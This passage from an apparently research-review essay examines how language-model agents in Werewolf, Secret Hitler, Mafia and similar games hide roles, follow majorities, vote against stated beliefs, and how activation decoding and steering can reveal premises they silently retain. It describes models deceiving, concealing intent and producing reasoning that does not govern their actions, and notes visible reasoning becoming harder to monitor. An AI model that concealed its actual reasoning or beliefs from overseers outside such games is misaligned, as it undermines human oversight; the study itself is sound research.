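GPT-5-mini never voted for its partner, and the weakest model did so most often. If partner votes were mostly a sophisticated trick, we would expect the best players to use them most. Qwen3 4B is an exception to the pattern, since it was no better than chance at finding werewolves but almost never voted for a partner. With only 58 votes, GPT-5-mini's true rate could also be as high as about 5%.

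The rules give a skilled werewolf little reason to vote for its partner. After the first night, all four villagers are usually still alive. If the village then eliminates one of its own, the two werewolves need only one more villager to die before the numbers are equal and they win. If it eliminates a werewolf, the remaining one needs three more deaths. Dead players' roles also stay hidden, so nobody would learn that a vote against a partner had hit a werewolf. GPT-5-mini never voted for a partner, but this may reflect sensible play under these rules and is weak evidence of whether it would sacrifice one elsewhere. Foaster, whose rules do reveal roles, reports that smaller models such as GPT-5-mini sacrifice partners too readily to look innocent. Running the same positions with and without the reveal would test whether this rule explains the difference.

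The habit of copying others could explain Qwen3 1.7B's figures. As a werewolf, it played against villagers from stronger models, most of which were good at finding werewolves, so copying them would often mean voting for its partner. As a villager, it could copy only other instances of itself and two stronger werewolves, so copying would often mean voting for an innocent player. He et al. do not draw this conclusion, but in another of their games they saw this model's players repeat one another's accusations word for word. Its record as a villager may also be poor partly because a vote for a dead player counted as wrong.

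The table probably understates how often werewolves voted for their partner while both were alive. The werewolf and village votes add up to 2,079 of the 2,082 votes that He and colleagues analysed, so the werewolf totals must include votes by werewolves whose partner was already dead. Qwen3 1.7B cast about 27 votes for a partner. It played both werewolves in 27 games, so it cast at most 54 votes on the first day, and it may have voted for its partner closer to half the time while both were alive.

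In *The Traitors*, a similar game, traitors seem never to have voted against each other. Curvo (2025) ran ten games with each of three models, and each game had ten agents, three of them traitors. The prompts told the traitors to deceive and avoid detection, and players' roles became public when they left, so a traitor could earn trust by voting against another traitor. But with all three models, the traitors got a perfect score for voting as a bloc. If this score means that all the living traitors chose the same target, none of them voted for another traitor, because that traitor would have had to vote for itself too.

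With two of the three models, only a third of the traitors survived on average, so they had many chances to abandon a doomed partner. Telling an agent to deceive evidently does not make it use every available deception. Voting as a bloc can also expose the group. In most of Flash's games in Foaster's benchmark, its werewolves formed an isolated pair in the election for mayor, who breaks tied votes, and this gave attentive villagers a clue.

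### Helping the majority in order to hide

A secret minority can also hide by supporting the other side's cause. Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, studied this by having models play the five-player version of Secret Hitler, in which three liberals face a fascist and Hitler. In each round, one player proposes a government and everyone votes on it. If approved, the government draws policy cards and enacts one. The liberals win by passing five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by passing six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have passed.

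Hitler therefore needs the liberals' trust, and can best gain it by behaving like a cooperative liberal. The five models Bauer tested won between 79.5% and 97.0% of their games as Hitler, but 24.1% to 59.3% as the ordinary fascist. Their opponents were simple programs that track players' reputations, so these figures are not comparable with win rates among people.

Bauer attributes the high win rates to an accidental match between the models and the best strategy. Language models learn to be agreeable, and a player in the Hitler role needs to look agreeable. If this is right, a model can conceal its role very well without planning to.

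Agreeableness alone does not explain the results. Gemma 3 12B approved 94.8% of proposed governments, compared with 53.1% for human players, yet it won the fewest games as Hitler. R1 Distill 70B approved 63.5% and won the most. These approval rates combine all roles, so it would be more informative to compare how the same model votes as Hitler and as a liberal in similar positions. If it approved governments equally often in both roles, its votes as Hitler would look like habit rather than concealment.

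Bauer also estimated how much each model improved its own side's prospects when it took part in a government. As Hitler, four of the five models lowered those prospects on average, even though they won most of the games. Bauer sees this as a sign that models struggle with deceptive roles. But a skilled Hitler who passed liberal policies to gain trust would also get a negative score, so the measure doesn't separate deliberate sacrifices from mistakes.

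Players who refuse to make any sacrifice to hide their role can lose far more often, as He and colleagues found in The Resistance, a game where hidden spies can sabotage the missions they join. GPT-5-mini wrote itself a strategy guide with a rule that spies should sabotage every mission that included both of them. This exposed the pair, and spies using the guide won one of 60 games, compared with about a third without it.

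To measure how long models stayed hidden in Secret Hitler, Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B read the game after each round and guess the player's role. Its guesses became more accurate as the game went on. This was partly inevitable, because "Unknown" counted as a successful deception and was a common answer early on, when there was little evidence. Reasoning models stayed hidden less well, partly because their private reasoning sometimes leaked into the public chat. Some weaker models may have stayed hidden better because they said less. The measure therefore shows whether a role stayed hidden, but not whether the agent tried to hide it.

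Bauer's study suggests that human players may stop hiding their roles once doing so is no longer useful. Bauer replayed the final rounds of games between experienced players and compared their votes with those of a program that never bluffs. The program approves every government when it plays as a liberal, and only governments that include a fascist when it plays as a fascist. Its votes matched the experts' about 85% of the time, compared with 54% for random votes and roughly 60% for the two larger language models. We would expect such close agreement if players stopped hiding their roles near the end of the game, but Bauer gives no matching figure for earlier rounds, so we can't tell whether their voting changed.

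He et al. found clearer signs of an agent adapting to blend in, but in its speech rather than its votes. In Undercover, each player describes a secret word without naming it, and a minority has a different word from the rest. No player knows which side they are on. GPT-5-mini was the only model that, as a minority player, switched to describing the majority's word after hearing the others. In one game, its word was "microscope" and the majority's was "telescope", but it talked about studying distant objects in the sky. Minority players that blended in this way were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% of those that kept describing their own word. Simple imitation could produce the same behaviour, but then we would expect weaker models to show it too.

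### Innocent players who join a vote

A villager may also join a vote to avoid drawing attention. This motive is harder to document because a villager has many other reasons to follow the group.

In one of Foaster's games, two werewolves built a case against Bob, a villager. Charlie, a witch running on GPT-5-mini, announced that it would vote for Bob "to avoid a split that helps wolves", and Bob lost by four votes to one. Charlie may also have wanted to hide its valuable role, but it would be unlikely to admit that in public. Only its private reasoning or a replay of the game could show whether concealment affected its vote.

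Jules, a witch running on Qwen3, comes closer to documented concealment. A werewolf named Hugo falsely claimed to be the witch, so Jules knew that Hugo was lying. Jules said nothing while the village eliminated Hugo's partner, Nina, and that night Jules poisoned Hugo. If Jules voted for Nina, it voted for someone other than its top suspect while keeping its role secret. But Foaster does not report Jules's vote, and Jules's published reasoning comes from the following night.

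An innocent player can also hide its evidence while still voting for the player it suspects. In a game where Foaster tracked voting intentions after every message, the seer, Eve, had secretly learned that Nina was a werewolf. Eve didn't reveal this and instead based its case on Nina's behaviour in the election for mayor. Eve's intention to eliminate Nina was 100% from its first message onward.

The other villagers in that game appear to have come round gradually:

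| Point in the discussion | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Eve's first message | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| After Nina and her partner defended themselves | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| After Bob committed to voting for Nina | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| End of the discussion | about 90% | 90–95% | about 90% |

These percentages are each player's willingness to eliminate Nina. Hugo's rose by 12 points and Liam's by 10 after Bob committed. Bob argued that Nina and her partner had answered in nearly identical terms, but Hugo and Liam may also have responded to someone finally committing. A player can be willing to eliminate Nina without believing she is guilty, so we cannot tell from the figures whether Bob persuaded them or they just went along with him. Foaster tracked only the villagers, so the figures leave out the werewolves, who had the strongest reason to hide.

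Following others can also be good play. He and colleagues replayed their Werewolf games without any discussion, and the share of votes for a werewolf among villagers other than the seer fell from 53% to 40%, about the level of random voting. The villagers also won fewer games, and giving each agent a turn to reason privately instead recovered little of that loss. The villagers had been benefiting from what other players told them, including the seer's discoveries. A villager who follows the group in this game may plausibly be doing so because it has learned something from the other players.

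Joining the majority may not be the safest way to avoid suspicion. In Foaster's benchmark, a witch played by Grok-4 voted for itself as mayor and defended the vote by saying that a werewolf would probably have joined the popular side to blend in. How much voting with the majority helps therefore depends on whether the other players distrust dissenters or followers more.

### Switching votes when nobody has a role to hide

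He and colleagues also ran two games without secret roles, Survivor and Dead Last, in which each player plays for itself. The players talk, then vote one another out until three remain. In Dead Last, a player leaves only if more than half of the players vote for them, so each player has to win support for its choice.

After a player urged the others to vote for a named player, 65% of the others' votes went to that player, compared with the 24% expected from random voting. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player. These figures may overstate the callers' influence, because players may call for votes that others already favour.

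Players who urged others to vote for someone voted that way themselves 83% of the time. When they didn't, weaker models tended to vote for players nobody had named, while stronger models switched to another player's call after their own call lost support. The stronger models' behaviour fits tactical coordination and cannot be an attempt to hide a role, because the games have no roles. A player might still switch to avoid becoming the next target, so the games do not entirely rule out fear of standing out.

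These figures show that capable models sometimes give up their first choice for a workable second one, so a similar switch in Werewolf is weak evidence of concealment by itself. None of the figures comes from Werewolf, so they don't measure how often werewolves or villagers follow a call.

### An agent built to follow the group

*Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes an agent entered in a Werewolf tournament for AI agents. Its developer explained that the agent voted with the crowd to avoid being voted out, whatever its role, because he or she thought there was too little information to find the werewolves reliably.

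Most of the agent's speech was fixed text with players' names filled in. It always claimed to be a seer and usually relayed an accusation against a randomly chosen player. At first it also voted at random. The other agents found it suspicious when its vote differed from everyone else's, so the developer made it follow the majority. After that change, the software reminded the language model whom the agent had last accused, then asked it who the group thought was the werewolf.

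The agent could accuse one player and then vote with the crowd for another without ever suspecting anyone, because the accusation was often random and the model was only answering a question about the group's opinion. In a game log, this would look like concealment.

The developer had a motive to conceal and wrote the plan down. But making the ballot secret would not change the agent's vote, because the prompt contains the same question whether or not anyone can see the answer. An experimenter who tried this would find no sign of concealment in the agent, even though the developer would have had no reason to add the rule if the votes had been secret from the start.

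The agent came first in the preliminary tournament and fifth in the final. These rankings don't show how much the voting rule helped, because the developer also changed many of the agent's speeches. In one of the changed speeches, the agent falsely said that the moderator had added a second seer.

### Whose intention the label describes

"Concealment" accurately describes the developer's purpose for the AGI-thon agent's votes, but it misleadingly suggests that the agent decided to conceal something, when it was following a rule. The label should therefore specify whose purpose it refers to.

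The distinction is less sharp when a prompt supplies the goal but leaves the method open. Curvo's traitors had instructions to deceive, but they still had to decide what to say and whom to vote for. If one of them had voted for a partner to look innocent, we could reasonably say it chose concealment as a way of following its instructions. Curvo acknowledges that it is often unclear whether an agent is misleading others strategically or just reasoning badly, so even this label would need evidence about the particular vote.

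One practical test is to change only the situation, for example by making the ballot secret, while keeping the software and prompt fixed. If the agent then votes differently, it is itself responding to the motive for concealment. If its votes change only when somebody rewrites its instructions, the purpose is better attributed to whoever wrote them.

Besides the guide for spies, GPT-5-mini wrote itself a guide for Werewolf after reading only the rules. It recommended voting for a player "to see who defends them", a strategic deviation meant to gather information rather than hide anything. Villagers using the guide cast 48% of their votes for a werewolf, compared with 68% without it. Werewolves used it even less effectively. In 95% of games, both werewolves called for such votes on the first day, and the villagers directed 82% of their votes at them.

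He and colleagues compared games with and without the guide, so we can be fairly confident that the guide caused these changes. By the approach above, the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the guide. But the same model that played the games had written it in an earlier session, so "the agent" could mean either the copy that voted or the model that made the plan. The copy that voted may have followed the guide's advice as mechanically as the AGI-thon agent followed its rule, even though no human had told it to vote that way.

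## Whether stated beliefs and written reasoning govern the choice

When an agent mechanically follows advice from a guide, the reason for its vote is in its prompt. But an agent might also vote for Alex while believing that Casey is guilty, even with no crowd to follow and nothing to hide. Such a mismatch between belief and vote is hard to establish in Mafia, because an observer can nearly always think of some reason for a strange vote. Researchers have instead looked for it in games where they can compute the best move for any given belief.

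The belief-action gap is the expected payoff of the best move minus that of the move the agent made, both calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a villager gives Casey a 60% chance of being guilty and Alex a 30% chance, and this villager alone decides who leaves. If removing a guilty player is worth 1 and removing an innocent one is worth 0, choosing Casey has an expected payoff of 0.6 and choosing Alex has one of 0.3. A villager that chooses Alex therefore has a gap of 0.3.

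### What models lose by not acting on their beliefs

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game. In the simplest, two players choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt lists the payoffs for each combination. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The other two are a three-player version of Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one card, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know.

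Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs both by asking them directly and by training a simple formula to predict the hidden fact from their activations just before they chose. The formula was more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks, including identifying the chameleon. An agent's vote might therefore contradict its stated suspicion because the statement left out something the model had worked out. But the formula finds any information that predicts the truth, whether or not the model uses it. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a different belief in the A-or-B games, the model's choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

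The researchers also computed the best choice under each belief in the A-or-B games. Suppose A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B always earns 3. A model that expects the opponent to play A 60% of the time should choose A, which earns 4.4 points on average. Always making the best choice for the decoded belief would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games.

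That figure overstates how often the models chose badly. It counts a game even if the model chose the better action with 90% probability, because always choosing that action would still earn slightly more. It is more useful to know that Llama's payoffs were 34.4% of the way from random to optimal. If its accuracy did not depend on the stakes, it gave the better action a probability of about 67%.

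GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model that the researchers could only prompt, did better. It would have gained by acting on its own stated belief in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. A Mafia player often has five or six candidates, but a villager whose only goal is to remove the guilty player can vote for its top suspect without calculating payoffs. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a villager would fail to act on its suspicion.

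Beliefs also became less responsive to new evidence as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that the evidence justified. For the decoded beliefs, the correlation between the two fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the A-or-B games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama increasingly under-reacted. A villager that keeps naming its first-day suspect may have the same problem. If so, its stated suspicion was already out of date when it voted.

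### Moves that barely follow the stated belief

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored every decision in five two-player games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters made about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs. After each move, the researchers used a separate call, which didn't include the move, to ask the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden state. They then used CFR+, the algorithm that Bi and Tanaka applied to Werewolf, to find every move that was best under that belief.

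The models made one of these moves 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 36% to 38% for random play. In match-ups where a model's move usually varied with the situation, Qwen2.5 14B beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral Nemo by 17. OLMo 2 13B did slightly worse than chance.

These models had only one opponent, so they had no majority to follow. They did have cards to hide, but a profitable bluff would not count as a mistake, because the calculation includes the value of later play.

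However, the belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent that could not be exploited, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent at all. The model may have held a different belief when choosing a move than when answering the belief prompt, and acted sensibly on it. Kingston and colleagues therefore call the result an inconsistency between two outputs and make no claim about internal beliefs. The stated beliefs were also inaccurate. On average, they were further from the correct probabilities against a perfect opponent than the beliefs of an agent that ignored all new evidence.

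Kingston and colleagues warn against comparing their percentages with the 21% agreement that Gao and colleagues found in Werewolf. Several moves can tie for best in the Kingston games, while the Werewolf figure counts only exact matches with one target. Kingston and colleagues recommend always reporting the chance level, which in their games ranged from 12% in Liar's Dice to 50% in Kuhn poker.

### Habits that have nothing to do with other players

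Some of the bad choices reflected a bias towards a particular letter label. When the best action was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still preferred A when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B instead, while models that reasoned before answering mostly lost the bias. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced Llama's bias but did not consistently improve the models' payoffs.

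A Mafia agent could have a similar preference for a name. To test for this, a researcher could swap "Alex" and "Casey" throughout the transcript, so that the evidence points to Alex and the four accusers attack Casey. An agent that had been following the accusers would now vote for Casey, while one that favours the name "Alex" would vote for Alex again, and its vote would appear to follow its suspicion.

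Other models hardly adjusted their moves to the situation. Kingston and colleagues looked at 38 match-ups in which good play required varying the move. In 10 of them, the model always made the same move when it had the same options. In Kuhn poker, for example, OLMo's move never depended on its card. This was partly because the models were run at temperature 0. Across a larger set of 46 match-ups, the number with a constant move fell from 16 to 5 when the temperature rose to 0.2.

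A vote can match an agent's stated suspicion by coincidence. For example, an agent that always votes for the last player accused will match its stated suspicion whenever that player is also its top suspect. To find out whether the suspicion governs the vote, researchers therefore need to change the evidence and see whether the suspicion and the vote both change.

### What changes when the model reasons first

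Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a setting with no other players. In a 9 × 9 grid maze, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions and compared the move the model made after reasoning with the one it made when forced to answer immediately.

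Researchers estimated a model's belief about its situation from its activations, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. The average gap between belief and action was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. Reasoning seemed to bring moves closer to beliefs, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise.

This drop is hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a unit of value may not mean the same thing in both. The fitted values also predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the fitted values.

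The evidence is clearer in three individual failures, where the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, in separate calls, that the way was blocked. Herding and concealment can't explain this, because the model had no group to follow and nothing to hide. But Okcu and colleagues picked these cases from a set of failures, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred move changed an average of six times per decision before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of 682 changes (2.1%) coincided with any of the model's six reported facts about the maze becoming right or wrong. A villager's intended vote might likewise alternate between Casey and Alex while its suspicion stays the same, and its final vote could depend on which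 name it favored when the alternation stopped.

The written text still strongly influenced the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. An unrelated neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

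### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

If text can change a move this easily, an agent's written reasoning might seem to be a good guide to its motive. That requires the conclusion to follow from the reasons and the action to follow from the conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested the two steps separately in Texas Hold'em poker. (This is not the Wang who analysed Werewolf.)

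For the main test, the agent wrote four labelled lines before acting. The first was its estimated chance of winning the hand, and the second was the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after that payment. The third restated a rule from the prompt: fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). The fourth was the decision.

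In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning and pot odds of 16.7%. The rule clearly required a raise, but Haiku concluded that it should call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". It then acted on that conclusion, which did not follow from the stated numbers and rule.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion contradicted the stated numbers and rule | 11.3% of decisions | 3.1% of decisions |
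| Action contradicted the conclusion | 0.7% of decisions | 1.4% of decisions |
| Errors from misapplying the rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Errors from a poor estimate of the chance of winning | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Errors in close decisions | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In the last three rows, an error is a decision that differed from the simulator's recommended action. The step from reasoning to conclusion failed about 16 times as often as the step from conclusion to action for Haiku, but only about twice as often for DeepSeek. The first row probably understates how often contradictions occurred, because Wang counted them only when the simulator also scored the decision as an error.

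Consistency was easier in the second step because the agent wrote its decision and its action in the same reply and only had to repeat itself. A private probe in Mafia gives the agent nothing to repeat when it votes, so low rates of contradiction within one reply do not imply that votes will match the answers to private probes.

Wang also shows how easily researchers can create an apparent mismatch by misreading an agent. When a program inferred Haiku's conclusions by searching its free-form reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", 26.4% of Haiku's actions appeared to contradict them. When Haiku wrote its decision on an explicit line, the figure was 0.7%. The program had often mistaken an option Haiku rejected for its conclusion. A program that searches Mafia speeches for suspicions could make the same error with "I suspected Alex at first, but Casey worries me more".

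In 99.5% of the cases where Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required. This suggests a cautious habit rather than random error, although most mistakes would have to be cautious if the rule called for a raise in most hands. The rule was also crude, and a good player might decline to raise against several opponents. Still, something other than the stated rule was influencing the decision. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats reduced misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

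### "I will vote with the group to stay safe"

Suppose the villager writes this sentence in its private notes and then votes for Alex. The vote matches the villager's written decision to vote with the group, but an agent usually carries out a decision it has just written down, so the match adds little evidence beyond the note itself. It does not establish that the villager decided this way because it wanted to stay safe.

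We need the villager's own estimates to check whether its conclusion follows from its reasoning. In the earlier example, an added risk of 10 percentage points gave dissent an expected loss of 0.05, compared with an expected gain of 0.03 from an honest vote. If the villager's notes contain similar numbers, they support voting with the group. If the added risk in the notes is only 2 percentage points, the expected loss falls to 0.01, and the villager should vote for Casey. "To stay safe" would then resemble Haiku's "marginal strength", a cautious phrase used for a decision that the agent's own figures do not support.

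The phrase is also ambiguous. The villager may want to be safe from the Mafia, which would be concealment, or from the other players' disapproval, which would be normative conformity. The phrase may also mean that Alex is the safer guess. Asking "Safe from what?" in a private probe could help distinguish these meanings, although the agent might make up an answer it had not considered before voting.

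A researcher could learn more by forcing the villager to vote before it writes anything. If it already votes for Alex in nearly every run, the note may only describe a choice the villager would have made anyway. If it votes for Casey before writing the note but for Alex afterward, the reasoning probably contributed. The maze experiment suggests that changing the note to "I will vote for Casey" would often change the vote too. That would show that the text affects the vote, but it wouldn't explain why the villager wrote the original sentence.

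A better test of the motive is to remove the risk of standing out. The researcher could make the ballot secret, tell the villager so, and let it write a new note. If it still writes that it will vote with the group to stay safe, the stated reason does not respond to the risk it seems to describe. If both the note and the vote change, fear of standing out becomes a much more plausible cause. The same test would strengthen the evidence from recorded plans to conceal a role.

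Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide in general, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute post about its tests of models before release.

### Measuring mismatches without a crowd or a secret

To find out how many mismatches in Mafia come from other players' influence, researchers need to know how often the same agent produces mismatches without that influence. They could take positions from real games, replace the four accusations against Alex with an evenly divided discussion, and hold a secret vote in the final round. The agent's ballot should have the same chance of removing whichever player it names, so that the agent has no reason to coordinate.

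The direction of the mismatches matters as much as their number. Suppose that an agent privately names Casey in 100 positions, and compare two possible sets of results:

| | Votes for Casey | Votes for Alex | Votes for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No majority and nothing to hide | 88 | 2 | 10 |
| Four accusers against Alex, public ballot | 86 | 12 | 2 |

Votes for Alex rise from 2 to 12, so the accusers or the public ballot seem to account for about ten of them. The mismatch rate obscures this effect because it rises only from 12% to 14%. If the agent had already cast 11 votes for Alex in the first version, a habit such as favouring the name would better explain most of the 12.

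Changing the discussion may also change the agent's suspicion, so researchers would have to probe the agent again in each version and compare positions where it still names Casey. They should also keep the number of mentions of Alex constant, perhaps by adding neutral remarks about Alex. Otherwise, an agent that repeats frequent names would appear to be following the accusers.

One prompt in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents a Werewolf transcript and asks the model whether to vote to eliminate a player called Jamie. Another presents the same transcript and asks how likely Jamie is to be a werewolf, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Researchers could adapt these prompts by asking the second question about every living player to find the model's top suspect, then offering a vote among all of them. Doing this with and without a majority would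 provide the baseline that MafiaScope's 28 mismatches lack.

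## Evidence from the activations of agents that give in

Votes, notes and answers to private probes are all text that an agent writes. Researchers who run an open-weight model can also examine its activations, which might show that an agent voting for Alex is still processing its case against Casey. The closest experiments so far concern agents that abandon a correct answer to a factual question.

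### How researchers decode activations

A language model processes text in successive layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). After the last layer, a fixed matrix of weights, *W<sub>U</sub>*, converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the most likely to come next.

The logit lens applies this final conversion to an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. The result can be poor because earlier layers need not encode information in the same form as the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Researchers measure how a small change in each number at layer *ℓ* affects each number in the last layer, and average the effects over many texts to get a matrix *J<sub>ℓ</sub>*. The token scores are then

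scores = *W<sub>U</sub>* norm(*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* *h<sub>ℓ</sub>*)

where *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the list of activations at layer *ℓ*, and norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its output. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the target of this method as information that a model does not output but could if asked. The lens mostly works on single tokens, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. It could pick up the name "Casey", but not a thought such as "Casey must not find out".

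Another common tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples, such as true and false statements. This section uses the term "classifier" instead, to avoid confusion with the private probes described earlier. The usual measure of a classifier is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random false statement as more suspect than a random true one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

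Like the formula that Sobotka and colleagues used, either tool can find information that the model may not use. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, and then checking whether the output changes.

### Reading a premise instead of an answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ziang Ni and Peng Zou first tried to decode an agent's own answer to a multiple-choice question at the moment it stated a different one. They tested the method on agents that a coordinator had told to report a particular letter regardless of their own answer. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so it could not detect even disagreement the researchers knew was there.

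They therefore looked for a premise of the answer. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Nobody in the experiment ever writes "Spain". The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent completes the statement alone. Only agents that answer correctly continue, and their answer stays in the transcript.
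2. Three scripted peers all assert the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again.
4. Just before the agent answers, the researchers apply the J-lens and check whether "Spain" is among the 100 highest-scoring tokens.

The models' vocabularies contain between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens, so an unrelated country rarely ranks in the top 100. The retention score is the share of readings in which the original premise ranks in the top 100, minus the share in which an unrelated control premise does. Ni and Zou averaged the score over certain layers of each model. They chose those layers using separate questions, before collecting the test data.

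The Sagrada Familia example illustrates the method but is not very typical of the results. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on a capital-city question. Most of the evidence comes from less familiar facts, such as which country a particular person's birth city is in.

### What the agents retained

| Model | Gave in | Retention score of agents that gave in | Gave in with earlier answer hidden | Retention score with earlier answer hidden |
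|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In the first three models, the activations of agents that had just adopted the peers' answer still contained a trace of the premise behind their own answer. The logit lens detected almost none of it, with scores between 0.00 and 0.06.

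The 0.85 calls for some caution because it comes from only 54 agents, and the questions on which they gave in already had unusually high scores before the peers spoke. A fairer comparison uses the same questions with peers who agree with the agent. By that measure, giving in weakened the trace in every model but did not remove it. The score fell to 89% of its value in Qwen3.5 4B, 52% in Qwen3.6 27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

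The scores also depend on how many top tokens the researchers counted. If only the top 10 count, Qwen3.5 4B scores 0.12 and the other three score 0. If the top 500 count, even Llama reaches 0.21.

### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

These traces could have a simpler explanation, since "Madrid" is still in the transcript when the agent answers again and reading it could be enough to activate "Spain". Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with the agent's first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in still represented the premise in all four models, including Llama. A model can evidently work out the premise again from the question, so a high retention score does not necessarily mean that the agent retained the premise from its first answer.

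Hiding the agents' own answers from them also changed how often they gave in. Qwen3.5 4B gave in on 89% of questions when its answer was hidden and 8% when it was visible. The rate also rose in Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma, but it fell in Llama. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less when their own answer stayed on paper in front of them, and a visible answer seems to have had a similar effect on the two Qwen models and Gemma.

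The comparison was exploratory, and the hidden answers were public statements, not private notes. Still, a Mafia agent's conformity may depend heavily on whether the software keeps the agent's earlier accusations in the text the agent reads. If so, two set-ups with the same model and rules could produce very different numbers of bandwagon votes.

### Can the premise bring the answer back?

Ni and Zou also took agents that had given in and added the direction for the original premise to their activations. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely next output in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5 4B and 19% in Qwen3.6 27B. Adding the direction for an unrelated premise had the same effect in 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. In Gemma, the original premise worked no better than an unrelated one, and in Llama it never worked. Adding the direction for the original answer worked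 in all four models, so the technique can change the output of Gemma and Llama.

The result is convincing only for the smaller Qwen model. The researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, and in the larger model the margins of error for the original and unrelated premises meet.

Steering also supplies the premise from outside. It shows that these models can still infer "Madrid" from "Spain" while their peers insist on Rome, but an agent that had sincerely accepted the peers' answer might respond to the same steering in the same way.

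### A premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou state explicitly that representing a premise does not establish what the agent believes. Suppose the villager suspected Casey because Casey contradicted an earlier remark. Four players then give good reasons to suspect Alex, and the villager changes its mind. It may still represent the contradiction when it votes, because the contradiction is still evidence. Decoding the case against Casey from the villager's activations would therefore be compatible with a sincere vote for Alex.

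A weak trace is not good evidence of persuasion either. In another control, a coordinator required every agent to state the wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and almost all complied. Nobody had given these agents a reason to change their minds, yet their retention scores were 0.25 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.04 for Qwen3.6 27B, 0.01 for Gemma and 0.00 for Llama. The same models had scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when answering alone. Ni and Zou suggest that an agent that knows what it has to say doesn't need to work out its own answer.

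These control scores come from the questions used to design the experiment, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the table. But if low retention indicated persuasion, the instructed agents would have been the most persuaded.

Decoded answers were also no more accurate than stated ones when three copies of a model debated freely. After one round of discussion, the most common stated answer was correct at least as often as the most common decoded one in every model (76% against 71% in Qwen3.5 4B). If the agents were suppressing a better judgement contained in their activations, the decoded answers should have been more accurate.

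*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) used a different method. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions while three models argued unanimously for a wrong answer, and Llama gave in on 76% of the questions. A classifier fitted to read the correct letter from Llama's activations without pressure was right only 19% of the time on its activations under pressure, below the 25% expected from guessing. Taken alone, this suggests that pressure replaces the correct answer.

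But this classifier reads the last layer, just before the model outputs its letter, so it largely reproduces that output. The paper's other test is more informative. Replacing the pressured activations with unpressured ones at layer 18 of 32, or any later layer, restored 96% of the lost probability of the correct answer. So the peers' influence had taken effect by about the middle of the network. This locates the change within the model but does not show whether it amounts to persuasion.

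### Why retention cannot identify concealment

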